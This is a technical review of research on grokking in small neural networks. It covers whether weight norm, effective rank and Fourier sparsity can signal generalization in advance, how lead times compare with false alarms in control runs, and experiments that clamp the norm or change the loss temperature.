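The embedding is the last of the four matrices to narrow, which is a drawback for weight-only measures because researchers usually compute them on the embedding. The other three matrices reach their halfway points when test accuracy is about 60%. Restricted loss falls earliest, and its lead might be longer than the table shows, because Mehendale and Chopra looked only at the 3,000 steps on either side of the onset and would have missed any earlier part of the fall.

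Since the output-based count needs data, it is useful here mainly as a check on effective rank. A falling effective rank accompanies a real loss of directions in the transformer, but not in the one-hidden-layer network trained on squared error.

### The norm at the onset

The norm starts falling much earlier than the rank starts its second fall. Truong and colleagues trained networks with an embedding and two more layers, using 12–16 seeds per setting. In their example with modulus 59, the total norm rose during memorization, peaked near step 340, and then fell under weight decay, and the networks grokked while it was falling.

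For a given weight decay coefficient, the networks grokked at nearly the same weight norm. With a coefficient of 1, the norm at the onset of grokking (90% test accuracy) was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs, a typical variation of 1–2%. With a coefficient of 3, it was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. The rest of the training setup therefore affects how quickly the network reaches this norm much more than it affects the norm itself.

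The value varies with weight decay and modulus, however. For modulus 59, it was about 63 with a decay coefficient of 0.3, about 55 with 1 and about 49 with 3. It rose with the modulus $p$, from 42 at $p = 29$ to 67 at $p = 97$, roughly in proportion to $p^{0.38}$. Using the norm as a warning would therefore require earlier runs with the same architecture, weight decay and modulus, or a formula fitted to such runs.

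Even then, the norm could not time the onset precisely. As test accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, the norm fell only from 55.0 to 54.2, a smaller change than the difference between training fractions. A norm close to the expected value would show that the network was near the transition, but not whether accuracy was still low or already high. Grokking also doesn't require this norm, since networks whose norm is held at other values also grok.

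LayerNorm changes which norm is worth measuring. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at the onset varied by 15–17% between training fractions, while the norm of the unembedding varied by only 3–5%. Because of LayerNorm, the sizes of the earlier matrices hardly affect the output, so they can drift. The unembedding comes after the last LayerNorm, so it still sets the size of the answer scores.

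### A norm alarm that goes off late

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, reports the opposite timing for the norm. ILDR is a measure of how well the network's internal vectors separate the possible answers on held-out data, and Golwala compared it with a simple norm alarm. The alarm goes off when the norm falls below 75% of its value at step 3,000. (The norm here is the sum of the separate norms of all the parameter arrays, not the square root of the total sum of squares.)

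Across eight seeds on multiplication modulo 97, the norm alarm came 200 to 900 steps after the onset (95% test accuracy), and 450 steps after it on average. In the same runs, ILDR led the onset by 950 steps. The norm alarm was also late in single runs with addition and division, other moduli, more layers and other training fractions.

By definition, the alarm can't go off before step 3,000, so a long lead is impossible in most of these runs. The eight networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, which limits the lead to 1,200 steps in the fastest run and 2,900 in the slowest. When Golwala trained on half the pairs, the network grokked at step 3,100, just 100 steps after the baseline. Any fall in the norm before step 3,000 lowers the baseline instead of counting toward the alarm.

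The alarm also requires a 25% fall in the norm, which is demanding. Weight decay alone would have produced that fall about 290 steps after the baseline. The alarm took between 1,700 and 3,800 steps, so the gradient of the loss must have counteracted the decay for much of that time. The alarm seems to mark when the network can do without many of its weights, which fits the cleanup phase.

The one exception is a two-layer transformer trained to compose permutations of five objects. It grokked at step 20,200, which was 12,600 steps after the norm alarm went off at step 7,600. In the discussion, Golwala puts the norm's change at around step 12,500, apparently confusing the length of the lead with the step at which the alarm went off. With only one seed, we can't tell whether the long lead came from the task, the larger network or something particular to that run. But Golwala's conclusion that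 the norm consistently lags holds only for the modular arithmetic runs.

### Fourier sparsity

There is less evidence from many runs about Fourier sparsity. Truong and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient of the embedding's Fourier powers rises while the norm falls toward its value at the onset. They don't date the rise separately, so its lead time can't be compared with those of the other measures. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the embedding's Fourier IPR rises before the onset in nearly every network that groks, but it also rises in the networks that never grok.

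Truong cites Sivasankar (2026), who used a Fourier-based measure of synchronization in the circuit. On modular addition, this measure reached its final level 500–3,000 steps before grokking, about 1,700 on average. The embedding's rank settles much later, which suggests that the waves can be in place well before the leftover directions are gone.

### Why the lead times disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from dating different events on similar curves. Take an invented network whose norm peaks at 60 at step 400 and falls to 50 by step 3,000, 46 by step 4,000 and 42 by step 5,000, when test accuracy reaches 95%. The norm then falls to 37.5 by step 5,500, 34 by step 6,000 and 31.2 by step 7,000, before levelling off at 30. With straight lines between these points, the same curve gives all of the following lead times:

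| Event dated | Step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 400 | 4,600 |
| 10% below the value at step 3,000 | 4,250 | 750 |
| Steepest fall | 5,000–5,500 | 0 to −500 |
| 25% below the value at step 3,000 | 5,500 | −500 |
| 90% of the fall remaining at the onset | 7,000 | −2,000 |

The peak gives the longest lead, but it would come at about the same step in a network that grokked at step 20,000. The alarm at 10% comes 750 steps before the onset. It would still come after the first visible improvement if test accuracy had already passed 10% at step 4,000.

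The measured lead times vary in much the same way:

| Measure | Network | Study | Event dated | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Embedding and two layers, modulus 59 | Truong and colleagues | Peak | Positive (peak near step 340) |
| Norm | One-layer transformer, multiplication, 8 seeds | Golwala | 25% below the value at step 3,000 | −450 |
| Norm | Two-layer transformer, permutations, 1 seed | Golwala | 25% below the value at step 3,000 | 12,600 |
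| Rank, MLP input matrix | One-layer transformer, 29 seeds | Mehendale and Chopra | Start of the second fall | 1,888 |
| Rank, MLP input matrix | The same | Mehendale and Chopra | Steepest fall | −905 |
| Rank, input matrix | One hidden layer, 15 seeds | Mehendale and Chopra | 1% below the maximum | −6,367 |
| Rank, input matrix | The same | Mehendale and Chopra | Steepest fall | −9,667 |
| Rank, all matrices | One-layer transformer, 1 seed shown | Yunis | Start of low rank | About 0, relative to the drop in test loss |
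| Rank, embedding | Embedding and two layers, norm held fixed | Truong | Settling | −18,000 (addition), −17,000 (multiplication) |
| Rank, embedding | Plain transformer, norm held fixed | Truong | Settling | −27,000 |

The steepest fall in rank comes about 900 steps after the onset in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers and about 9,700 steps after it in their one-hidden-layer network. Both figures are for the same event, so a different definition can't explain the gap. The transformers lose memorizing directions during the transition, under strong weight decay. In the other network, rank falls because a few directions grow, and this happens long after the transition. Switching that network to cross-entropy, or raising its weight decay to the transformer's rate per step, did not make its rank fall during the transition, so Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference to the architecture.

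The accuracy threshold that defines the onset matters less. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, average test accuracy rose from 82% to 97% over the 500 steps before the onset, so using a threshold of 90% instead of 95% would probably move the onset by only a few hundred steps. That could noticeably change a lag of 450 steps, but not one of 18,000.

A later onset can also lengthen a lag. When Truong raised the accuracy level for onset from 90% to 99%, the lag for addition grew from 18,000 to 20,000 steps. The rank had already fallen further by the later onset, so 90% of the remaining fall was a stricter target and took longer to reach.

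## Runs where the weight signal and generalization disagree

The lead times reported so far come from networks that grokked, so they cannot show whether the same signals appear in networks that never generalize.

All 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers that grokked had memorized their training data by step 250, on average about 11,700 steps before grokking began. None of the weight measures they tested as alarms gave as long a lead. But the seven transformers that never grokked had also memorized their training data by step 250, so an alarm triggered by memorization would have been false in all seven.

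Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, makes the same point with more runs. Of 180 two-layer transformers trained on nine tasks, 179 grokked, and all 179 memorized their training data first. The paper tests a measure of synchronization, the degree to which hidden neurons share the same strongest frequency. In every task, memorization preceded grokking by more steps on average than synchronization did. But all the runs of a given task memorized at the same checkpoint, so the timing of memorization could not predict which run would grok first. Synchronization was only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.18 between its timing and that of grokking.

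Sivasankar has withdrawn the paper's original claims that synchronization is a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit. The experiment behind the causal claim changed weight decay after synchronization, but not synchronization itself. The revised paper also drops the results on modular addition, so the lead of about 1,700 steps that Truong cites for that task is now weak evidence. The measure also uses neuron activations, so it is not weight-only.

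### Fourier sparsity rises in networks that never grok

Mehendale and Chopra tested the Fourier IPR as an alarm. For each run, they set the alarm level three standard deviations above the mean IPR in a baseline window at the start of training. Their controls were five one-hidden-layer networks trained on shuffled answers and seven transformers that memorized but did not grok within 25,000 steps. They also tested the spectral IPR, which applies the same formula to a matrix's singular values. It rises when a few directions dominate, so it is a kind of rank measure.

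| Measure | Baseline window (steps) | Alarms before the onset | False alarms in controls | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier IPR, one-hidden-layer network | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Fourier IPR, transformer embedding | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
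| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| Spectral IPR, transformer MLP input matrix | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 3,125 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 750 |

With the longest window, an early alarm was possible for only nine of the 14 transformers, because the other five had grokked by the time the window ended. The Fourier IPR gave an early alarm for every network where one was possible, but it also gave a false alarm for every control.

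In the one-hidden-layer network, the length of the lead is also arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of window. The alarm went off at the first logged step after the window in at least 14 of the 15 runs, whichever window Mehendale and Chopra used. These networks grokked at around step 12,500, so a 2,500-step window gives a lead of about 10,000 steps and a 10,000-step window gives a lead of about 2,500.

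An alarm of this kind responds to any steady trend. Suppose a measure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during the baseline window. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.29, so the alarm level, three standard deviations above the mean, is 1.37. If the measure keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches that level 1.37 window lengths after the start of the baseline, whether or not the network groks.

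The alarm also does not depend on how far the measure rises. In one-hidden-layer networks that grok, the Fourier IPR rises from about 0.02 to 0.46. A fixed threshold in that range might exclude the networks trained on shuffled answers, but choosing it would require knowing what value to expect.

The seven transformer controls are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Three had a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, three had 0.3, and one had the standard coefficient of 1. The six with weak decay may have needed more time to generalize. Final test accuracy was 9–13% in the networks with a coefficient of 0.3 and 8% in the one with the standard coefficient, while chance is 1%. Some of these networks may therefore have contained part of a general circuit, and the rise in the embedding's IPR may have reflected it. If so, these were not strictly false alarms, though the IPR would still be a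 poor predictor of when a network will grok.

The networks trained on shuffled answers don't have this problem, but they have a different architecture, in which the alarm goes off at the end of almost any window.

### Rank separates the two groups better, but late

Weight decay causes an early fall in rank in every transformer, so Mehendale and Chopra had to exclude this fall before comparing ranks. At the standard decay of 0.1% per step, about 2% of each random initial weight remains after 4,000 steps ($0.999^{4000} \approx 0.018$). The rank falls because the gradient of the loss maintains some directions while the others shrink.

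A hypothetical matrix has 120 equally strong directions, and the gradient maintains 70 of them. After 4,000 steps, the other 50 have shrunk to 1.8% of their original strength, and the effective rank has fallen from 120 to about 75. This is 62% of its starting value, close to the plateau of about 60% in the real transformers. The effective rank falls by the same amount whether the 70 directions store memorized answers or a general rule.

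Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured the fall in the effective rank of the MLP's input matrix from step 4,000 onward. The rank fell by 60% on average in the transformers that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven controls that did not. Its steepest fall was also faster in the transformers that grokked, at 10.4 units per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.1–4.6 in the controls.

This comparison probably understates the difference. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, 67% of each initial weight is left at step 4,000 and 8% at step 25,000. Part of the 22–23% fall in those three networks therefore comes from the slow decay of their initial weights. The control with the standard coefficient had the smallest fall, 15%.

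The final weights differ clearly in most matrices. The table gives the number of directions that hold 99% of each matrix's sum of squares at the end of training. It also gives the output-based count, which requires data, for comparison. For the networks that grokked, the output-based count was measured 3,000 steps after onset.

| Matrix | Directions for 99%, grokked | Directions for 99%, not grokked | Output-based count, grokked | Output-based count, not grokked |
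|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding $W_E$ | 30 | 34–44 | 9 | 23–38 |
| Unembedding $W_U$ | 24 | 62–73 | 9 | 53–83 |
| MLP input matrix | 18 | 68–84 | 14 | 26–37 |
| MLP output matrix | 12 | 61–79 | 9 | 48–69 |

The embedding separates the groups least when only the weights are used. The count for networks that grokked has a standard deviation of 4, so the control with 34 directions is well within their normal range. Yet the output-based count for the embedding separates the groups easily. The embeddings of networks that grokked contain many weak directions that the network barely uses. About nine directions hold 95% of the sum of squares, and reaching 99% takes about 22 more. A lower cutoff would exclude most of these weak directions.

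The other matrices separate the groups well, but only once a network has started to generalize. At step 5,000, before any network had grokked, the MLP's input matrix needed 73.5 directions on average in the 29 networks that would later grok and 75 in the control with the same weight decay. By step 15,000, the average was 22 in the networks that had grokked and 67 in the eight that had not yet grokked, compared with 81 in the control. The gap between 67 and 81 might be an early sign of grokking, but with only one control, it could also be ordinary variation between seeds.

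A large drop in rank is specific to grokking in the one-hidden-layer network too. Rank fell by 10.5% in networks that grokked and by 1.1% in those trained on shuffled answers. But in this network the drop starts thousands of steps after the onset of grokking, so it can only confirm that the network has already generalized.

### Detectors tested against controls

Several studies have built detectors from more elaborate measures and tested them on runs that never generalize. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, builds one from updates to the attention weights. The detector computes the inner product of every pair of updates in a window of 20 consecutive updates and tracks the gap between the second and third largest eigenvalues of the resulting 20 × 20 matrix. Xu interprets a shrinking gap as a sign that the updates are concentrating on a few directions.

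Xu trained 36 two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, with a weight decay coefficient of 1 or 0 and three seeds for each combination. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked. It shrank by a comparable amount in only one of the 24 runs that did not grok.

This detector uses only weights, but it needs them from many consecutive steps. Xu's comparison doesn't show that the detector gives any advance warning, because the shrinkage is the ratio between the gap early in training and the gap after grokking.

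The controls are also weaker evidence than one false alarm in 24 suggests. Eighteen had no weight decay. Decay contributes to every update, so the updates in these networks could look different for reasons unrelated to generalization. Only six controls had the standard decay, all trained on two operations that the networks failed to learn. The false alarm was among these six.

The size of the gap also depends on the size of the updates. The eigenvalues grow with the square of the update size, so making the updates 6.3 times smaller without changing their directions would shrink the gap 40-fold, which is the average decrease in the grokking runs.

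*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also compares grokking runs at a decay coefficient of 1 with controls that have no decay, and with simulated random walks whose steps are the same sizes as the real updates. The random-walk comparison can show that the weights move in a more organized way than chance would produce, but the weights of a network that is only memorizing might do so too.

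A detector based on the weight norm shows how misleading controls without weight decay can be. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, use only a log of the norm over training. From short stretches of this log, they estimate a local dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that drive the norm's fluctuations, and look for a brief dip around the step where the network generalizes. With 24 of 26 estimator settings, the dip was deeper in every grokking run than in any control.

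Karlov and Kravatskiy's transformer controls had no weight decay, though, which changes the trend of the norm. When they subtracted a straight line from the norm in each window, none of the 26 settings separated the two groups. The detector had apparently responded to the trend, and so perhaps to whether weight decay was used. It was also not designed to give advance warning, because they searched for the dip from 1,000 steps before generalization to 2,000 steps after it.

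Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report lead times and false alarms together. Their detector records the log probability the network assigns to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, then fits a linear model to how the distribution of these values changes over time. The alarm goes off when the linear model's error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. The detector runs the network on labeled training examples, so it is not weight-only, but it needs no test examples.

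On 17 new runs, the alarm went off in four of the five that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. It also went off in six of the 12 that did not grok. A more sensitive alarm went off in all five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but also in 11 of the 12 others. On a second set of runs with different seeds, the original alarm missed every network that grokked.

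The detector is much better at ranking runs than at timing alarms. A random run that grokked scores higher than a random run that did not about 93% of the time. But it is harder to decide during training whether the current value is high enough to matter than to rank whole runs. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a way to locate transitions for further inspection and do not claim that it predicts grokking in general.

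### Networks that grok while their norm rises

A signal can also fail by not appearing in networks that do generalize. Nanda and colleagues' transformer needs weight decay or another form of regularization to grok, and its norm falls well before the onset. Other networks grok without weight decay while their norm rises:

- *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) shows this in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic, and again on a polynomial regression task.
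- *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it for modular addition and subtraction with the Adam optimizer. The norm rose continuously, and the networks that had generalized ended with larger norms than they started with.
- Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found it in a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. They cite Golechha (2024) for an earlier observation of the same kind.

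An alarm that waits for the norm to fall would miss all of these networks.

Whether the norm rises or falls probably depends on how large the initial weights are relative to what the task requires. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, the input matrix has 128 × 194 random entries with a variance of 1, so its initial norm is about $\sqrt{128 \times 194} \approx 158$. The network also scales down its inputs and outputs, so a typical initial output is about 0.002. The training target for the right answer is 1, so the network cannot fit the data without much larger weights. By step 20,000, the input matrix's norm is 731, or 4.6 times its initial value.

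The weight norm falls before grokking only if memorization has pushed it above the level that the general circuit needs, as it did in Truong and colleagues' networks. Using a falling norm as a sign of coming grokking therefore relies on an assumption about the initial weights and the loss function, and a network can generalize normally even when that assumption is false.

The norm can also fail to reflect a loss of generalization. Prakash and Martin trained their digit classifier for about ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and later collapsed to 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also stopped generalizing when they trained it far beyond the usual point. In their comparison, the norm and three measures proposed by Golechha tracked the first two phases, memorization and grokking, but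 did not identify the collapse.

Prakash and Martin propose two other weight-only measures. One is the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of each layer's correlation matrix. In the digit classifier, the average exponent was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse, but the drop coincided with grokking rather than preceding it. On modular addition, Prakash and Martin found the power law very hard to fit reliably.

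The second measure involves shuffling the entries of a weight matrix and checking whether the shuffled matrix has eigenvalues too large for a random matrix. Many such eigenvalues appeared in both networks when generalization collapsed, so the measure is more useful for detecting the later collapse than for predicting grokking.

### A network whose sparsity and rank are misleading

Measures of sparsity and rank also fail on Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, which was trained on squared error. Its neurons spread over about 45 of the 48 frequencies, and the pooled spectrum hardly changes as the network groks. About 41 frequencies held 90% of the power at step 10,000, when test accuracy was 37%, and between 38 and 39 did at step 15,000, when it was 100%. A perfectly flat spectrum would need 44, so this count gives little reason to think that the network had learned a periodic solution.

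The effective rank does fall eventually, but the optimizer's settings determine how far. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. At step 20,000 the gradients are so small that $\sqrt{v}$ is below $\epsilon$ for 87% of the weights, and by step 100,000 for almost all of them. The update then becomes gradient descent with momentum and an effective learning rate of $0.001/10^{-8} = 100{,}000$.

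To test whether this causes the fall in rank, Mehendale and Chopra took three networks that had already generalized and continued training them from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different values of $\epsilon$. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every run.

| $\epsilon$ | Effective learning rate | Norm of input matrix | Largest singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | – | 726 | 111 | 115.1 |
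| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 658 | 85 | 117.8 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 775 | 120 | 114.8 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 100,000 | 1,040 | 203 | 104.8 |
| $10^{-9}$ | At most 1,000,000 | 1,582 | 318 | 94.7 |

Both the norm and the rank can rise or fall, depending on a constant normally used for numerical stability. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1,000 also ended with an effective rank of 117.8, so the effective learning rate is the cause, not something particular to Adam. The network generalizes equally well without the late fall in rank.

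For a network with two hidden layers, *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses the sizes of the outgoing weights of neurons in the first hidden layer to estimate how many of those neurons are in use. With ordinary training, the effective share in use falls from 99.7% when the network first fits its training data to 59–67% when test accuracy reaches 95%. This looks like a good weight-only signal, since most of the change happens during the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

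The signal disappears, however, when the training procedure rescales the gradients to be the same size for every neuron. The network then learns the same Fourier algorithm with 99% of its neurons in use, and its test accuracy is 97.6% instead of 99.8%. The number of neurons in use therefore depends on the training method, and a network can find the general solution without using fewer neurons.

### The trade-off between early and specific signals

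In these tests, the early weight-only signals also appear in networks that don't grok, while the signals that distinguish grokking networks from the others appear during or after the rise in test accuracy. The transformers' spectral IPR shows this trade-off in a single measure. When Mehendale and Chopra lengthened its baseline window from 2,500 to 10,000 steps, false alarms fell from seven of seven to three of seven, but the median lead also fell from 3,125 to 750 steps. Wang and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they set their detector's threshold.

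The trade-off in the transformer plausibly arises because waves can build up in the embedding long before cleanup, or even if cleanup never follows. The later fall in rank reflects cleanup itself, when test accuracy is already rising, so it can't come much earlier.

In Mehendale and Chopra's tests, only the size of the gradient avoided the trade-off. With a 5,000-step window, it gave an early alarm in all 15 one-hidden-layer networks that grokked, with a median lead of 2,500 steps and no false alarms. It isn't a weight-only measure, since computing the gradient requires training data. This was the only successful combination of measure, window and threshold among the 63 tested. A 2,500-step window gave false alarms in all five controls, and a 10,000-step window gave an early alarm in only three of the 15 networks. Mehendale and Chopra treat the result as exploratory.

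For weight-only measures, the evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from this one study. Xu's results are some evidence that certain signals are specific, but they don't establish when those signals appear. Sivasankar's results show that a lead proves little, but only one of the 180 runs failed to grok, so a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from them. The case against early signals in transformers therefore rests largely on seven controls, only one of which had the standard weight decay. These are too few to rule out a weight-only signal that is both early and specific. A better test would train transformers on shuffled answers with the standard decay.

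## Interventions on norm, rank and embeddings

Researchers have to intervene to test whether a small norm, a low rank or a sparse embedding helps to cause grokking, because comparing runs that grok with runs that do not can't show this.

The easiest intervention is to change a training setting. Golwala waited until ILDR signalled the transition, then changed the weight decay or the learning rate. Across three seeds, tripling the weight decay at that point made grokking start 300 to 800 steps earlier. Cutting it to a tenth delayed the average onset from about step 5,600 to step 16,300, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth stopped two of the three networks from grokking. Weight decay therefore still affects grokking late in the delay, but changing it can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the rank or the sparsity.

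### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues clamped the weight norm to isolate its effect. After every training step from a chosen point on, they multiplied all three weight matrices by the same number to return the total norm to a set value. They expressed this value as a multiple $\rho$ of the natural norm, which is the norm at which unclamped networks grok. For modulus 59, the natural norm is 54.6. Runs with and without the clamp shared the same initial weights, data split and training steps before the clamp began.

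| Multiple $\rho$ | Norm | Median onset (90% test accuracy), learning rate 0.001 | Median onset, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm the clamp imposed, so grokking doesn't require a particular norm. But the norm strongly affects the timing. At a learning rate of 0.001, a 53% larger norm made grokking take 19 times as long. Some seeds at the highest norm had not grokked when training stopped at step 30,000, so the true median time at that norm is slightly higher than the measured one. No seed at that norm had grokked by step 20,000, so an earlier version of the study, which stopped training there, concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

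A finer sweep gave an exponential law,

$$T_{\text{onset}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.6,$$

for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.25. Each increase of 9% of the natural norm doubles the time to grok. The law breaks down at both ends. At $\rho = 1.30$, networks with modulus 59 took about 70% of the predicted time, and networks with modulus 41 took only 39%. With modulus 31 and $\rho = 0.85$, the networks memorized but did not grok in the time allowed, perhaps because the norm was too small for the task.

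Truong and colleagues also conclude that one exponent, about 7.5, fits moduli from 41 to 71. Their estimates for individual moduli fall steadily from 7.9 to 7.1 as the modulus grows, which they attribute to noise, but the decline looks real over a wider range. A follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), fitted the law to five moduli from 43 to 113, using the norm itself instead of its multiple of the natural norm. Converted to multiples, those slopes give an exponent of about 8.7 for modulus 43 and 6.1 for modulus 113.

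Rescaling the norm once affects the onset much less than clamping it does. When Truong and colleagues set the norm once to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its natural value, then let training continue freely, the onset stayed within about 15% of its usual time. Shrinking any one matrix by 20% moved the onset by about 3%. Starting with smaller weights had no lasting effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

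To test whether the repeated rescaling causes the delay regardless of the norm it maintains, Truong trained networks to step 800, after memorization, and then continued each one in several ways from the same saved weights. Holding the norm 15% above its value at step 800 made grokking take 3.3–3.4 times as long as holding it at that value. Both continuations rescale the weights at every step, so the difference must come from the norm they maintain.

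### Is the clamp only another form of regularization?

Clamping the norm below its natural value might simply act like stronger weight decay. To check, Truong and colleagues trained networks without a clamp, using decay coefficients from 1 to 8, and plotted the time to grok against the norm at the onset. The low-norm clamped runs fell on the same curve, so they give no evidence that clamping has an effect separate from that of weight decay.

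The high-norm clamps did not fall on it, and Truong and colleagues conclude that no weight decay setting can reproduce those slow, high-norm runs. Their control doesn't support a claim that broad, because it included no weight decay coefficient below 1. With a coefficient of 0.3, their freely trained networks grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the clamp at $\rho = 1.15$. To test the claim, they would have to compare grokking times at that norm with and without the clamp.

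The clamp also removes most of the effect of weight decay. If $G$ is AdamW's update before decay, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the decay coefficient and $s$ the clamp's rescaling factor, one step gives

$$s\left[(1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta G\right] = s(1-\eta\lambda)\left[W - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}\,G\right].$$

The clamp fixes the overall scale of the weights, so weight decay only makes the update slightly larger, by 0.1% when $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. These networks therefore grok with almost no uniform shrinkage of their weights. The gradient of the loss must be moving weight from memorization to the general circuit, which fits the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues. The embedding's rank can also fall while the norm is held fixed, as it did in Truong's long runs.

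The size of each update relative to the weights can't account for the clamp's 19-fold delay. Lyle and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking to this ratio, and a larger norm lowers it. But going from $\rho = 0.85$ to 1.30 lowers the ratio by only about a third if the updates stay the same size. Raising the learning rate eightfold increases the ratio far more, yet it moved the onset by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

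### Why a larger norm delays grokking

Scaling up the weights also scales up the answer scores, and the clamp can't separate the two. Truong separated them by dividing the scores by a fixed temperature $\tau$ before computing the loss. Raising $\tau$ shrinks the scores in the loss but leaves the weight norm unchanged.

For modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% delayed the median onset from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Truong then kept the norm high and raised the temperature $\tau$ until the scores returned to their original size. This brought the onset back to about step 5,200, removing 83% of the added delay, compared with 89% for modulus 97. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the size of the scores explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset time, and adding the norm explained only 1–2% more. This result is weaker evidence than the temperature intervention, because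 Truong measured the scores at onset rather than setting them independently.

Large scores matter because cross-entropy gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. Suppose the right answer scores 10 higher than each of 58 wrong answers. The wrong answers then have a combined probability of about 0.26%. If all the scores grow by 30%, the gap becomes 13 and that probability falls to 0.013%, a twentyfold drop. The training pairs then produce much smaller gradients, even though the ranking of the answers is the same. However, AdamW largely compensates for uniformly small gradients, so this alone may not explain the delay.

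At modulus 59, changing the temperature moved the onset by thousands of steps but the memorization step only from 175 to 200, so it did not simply speed up all of training. The effect was in the same direction in a transformer without LayerNorm. With that model's norm held high, raising the temperature moved the onset earlier, from step 16,100 to step 3,500.

With squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so the temperature has little effect on it. Raising the norm by 15% still delayed grokking, but only by a factor of 1.7–1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. Truong does not identify the cause of this remaining delay. The norm therefore affects timing in more than one way, and the loss function determines which matters most.

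### How LayerNorm breaks the link

Under cross-entropy, the clamp acts mainly by changing the size of the answer scores. In a transformer with LayerNorm, only the unembedding's norm still sets that size, because LayerNorm cancels most of the effect of changing the earlier matrices' norms. Even the unembedding's norm has only a modest effect on grokking time, though. When Truong and colleagues held it above its natural value, grokking took at most about twice as long, and holding an earlier matrix's norm high had a similar effect.

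Removing LayerNorm restored the exponential law, with an exponent of 15.5, about twice that of the network without attention. At this exponent, an increase of 4–5% of the natural norm doubles the time to grok. The median onset rose from step 718 at $\rho = 0.85$ to step 6,608 at 1.00 and step 73,966 at 1.15. The practical lesson for anyone using the norm as a measure is to find out which matrices set the size of the scores before adding their norms together.

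### A norm-matched control that points the other way

Truong, Truong and colleagues argue in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) that the immediate driver of grokking is a change in the network's activations, not the norm. They measure the spectral entropy of the final internal vectors over a sample of inputs. This entropy falls as the vectors concentrate on fewer directions. In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97, the drop preceded every onset of grokking, by about 1,000 steps on average. Measuring the entropy requires running the network, so it is not a weight-only measure.

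To interfere with the drop, they replaced each example's final vector during training with a mixture of 90% of itself and 10% of another example's vector. This delayed the average onset of grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420. In a control with the same mixing, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed the same path as in ordinary runs. Of the 30 networks, 28 grokked, with an average onset at step 22,664. Because grokking was late even when the norm followed its ordinary path, they conclude that entropy is the main driver.

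The control shows that something other than the norm can delay grokking, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the norm. When the norm was also matched, grokking began 3,244 steps later than with mixing alone. This gap suggests that the norm matters, although the large variation between seeds could also explain it.

Besides keeping the entropy high, mixing adds part of another example, usually one with a different answer, to every vector, which makes the training task harder. The authors acknowledge that altered gradients or changes in AdamW's internal averages could contribute to the delay. Their results also count against a fall in entropy as a sufficient cause of grokking. In a network without attention, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the usual threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

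The two norm experiments are therefore compatible. Changing the norm with the clamp changes the timing, but the mixing experiment shows that a normal norm does not guarantee normal timing. Further evidence for the second point comes from Minegishi and colleagues, who found, according to Truong and colleagues, that a suitably chosen sparse subnetwork generalizes faster than a dense network with the same norm.

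### Capping the rank

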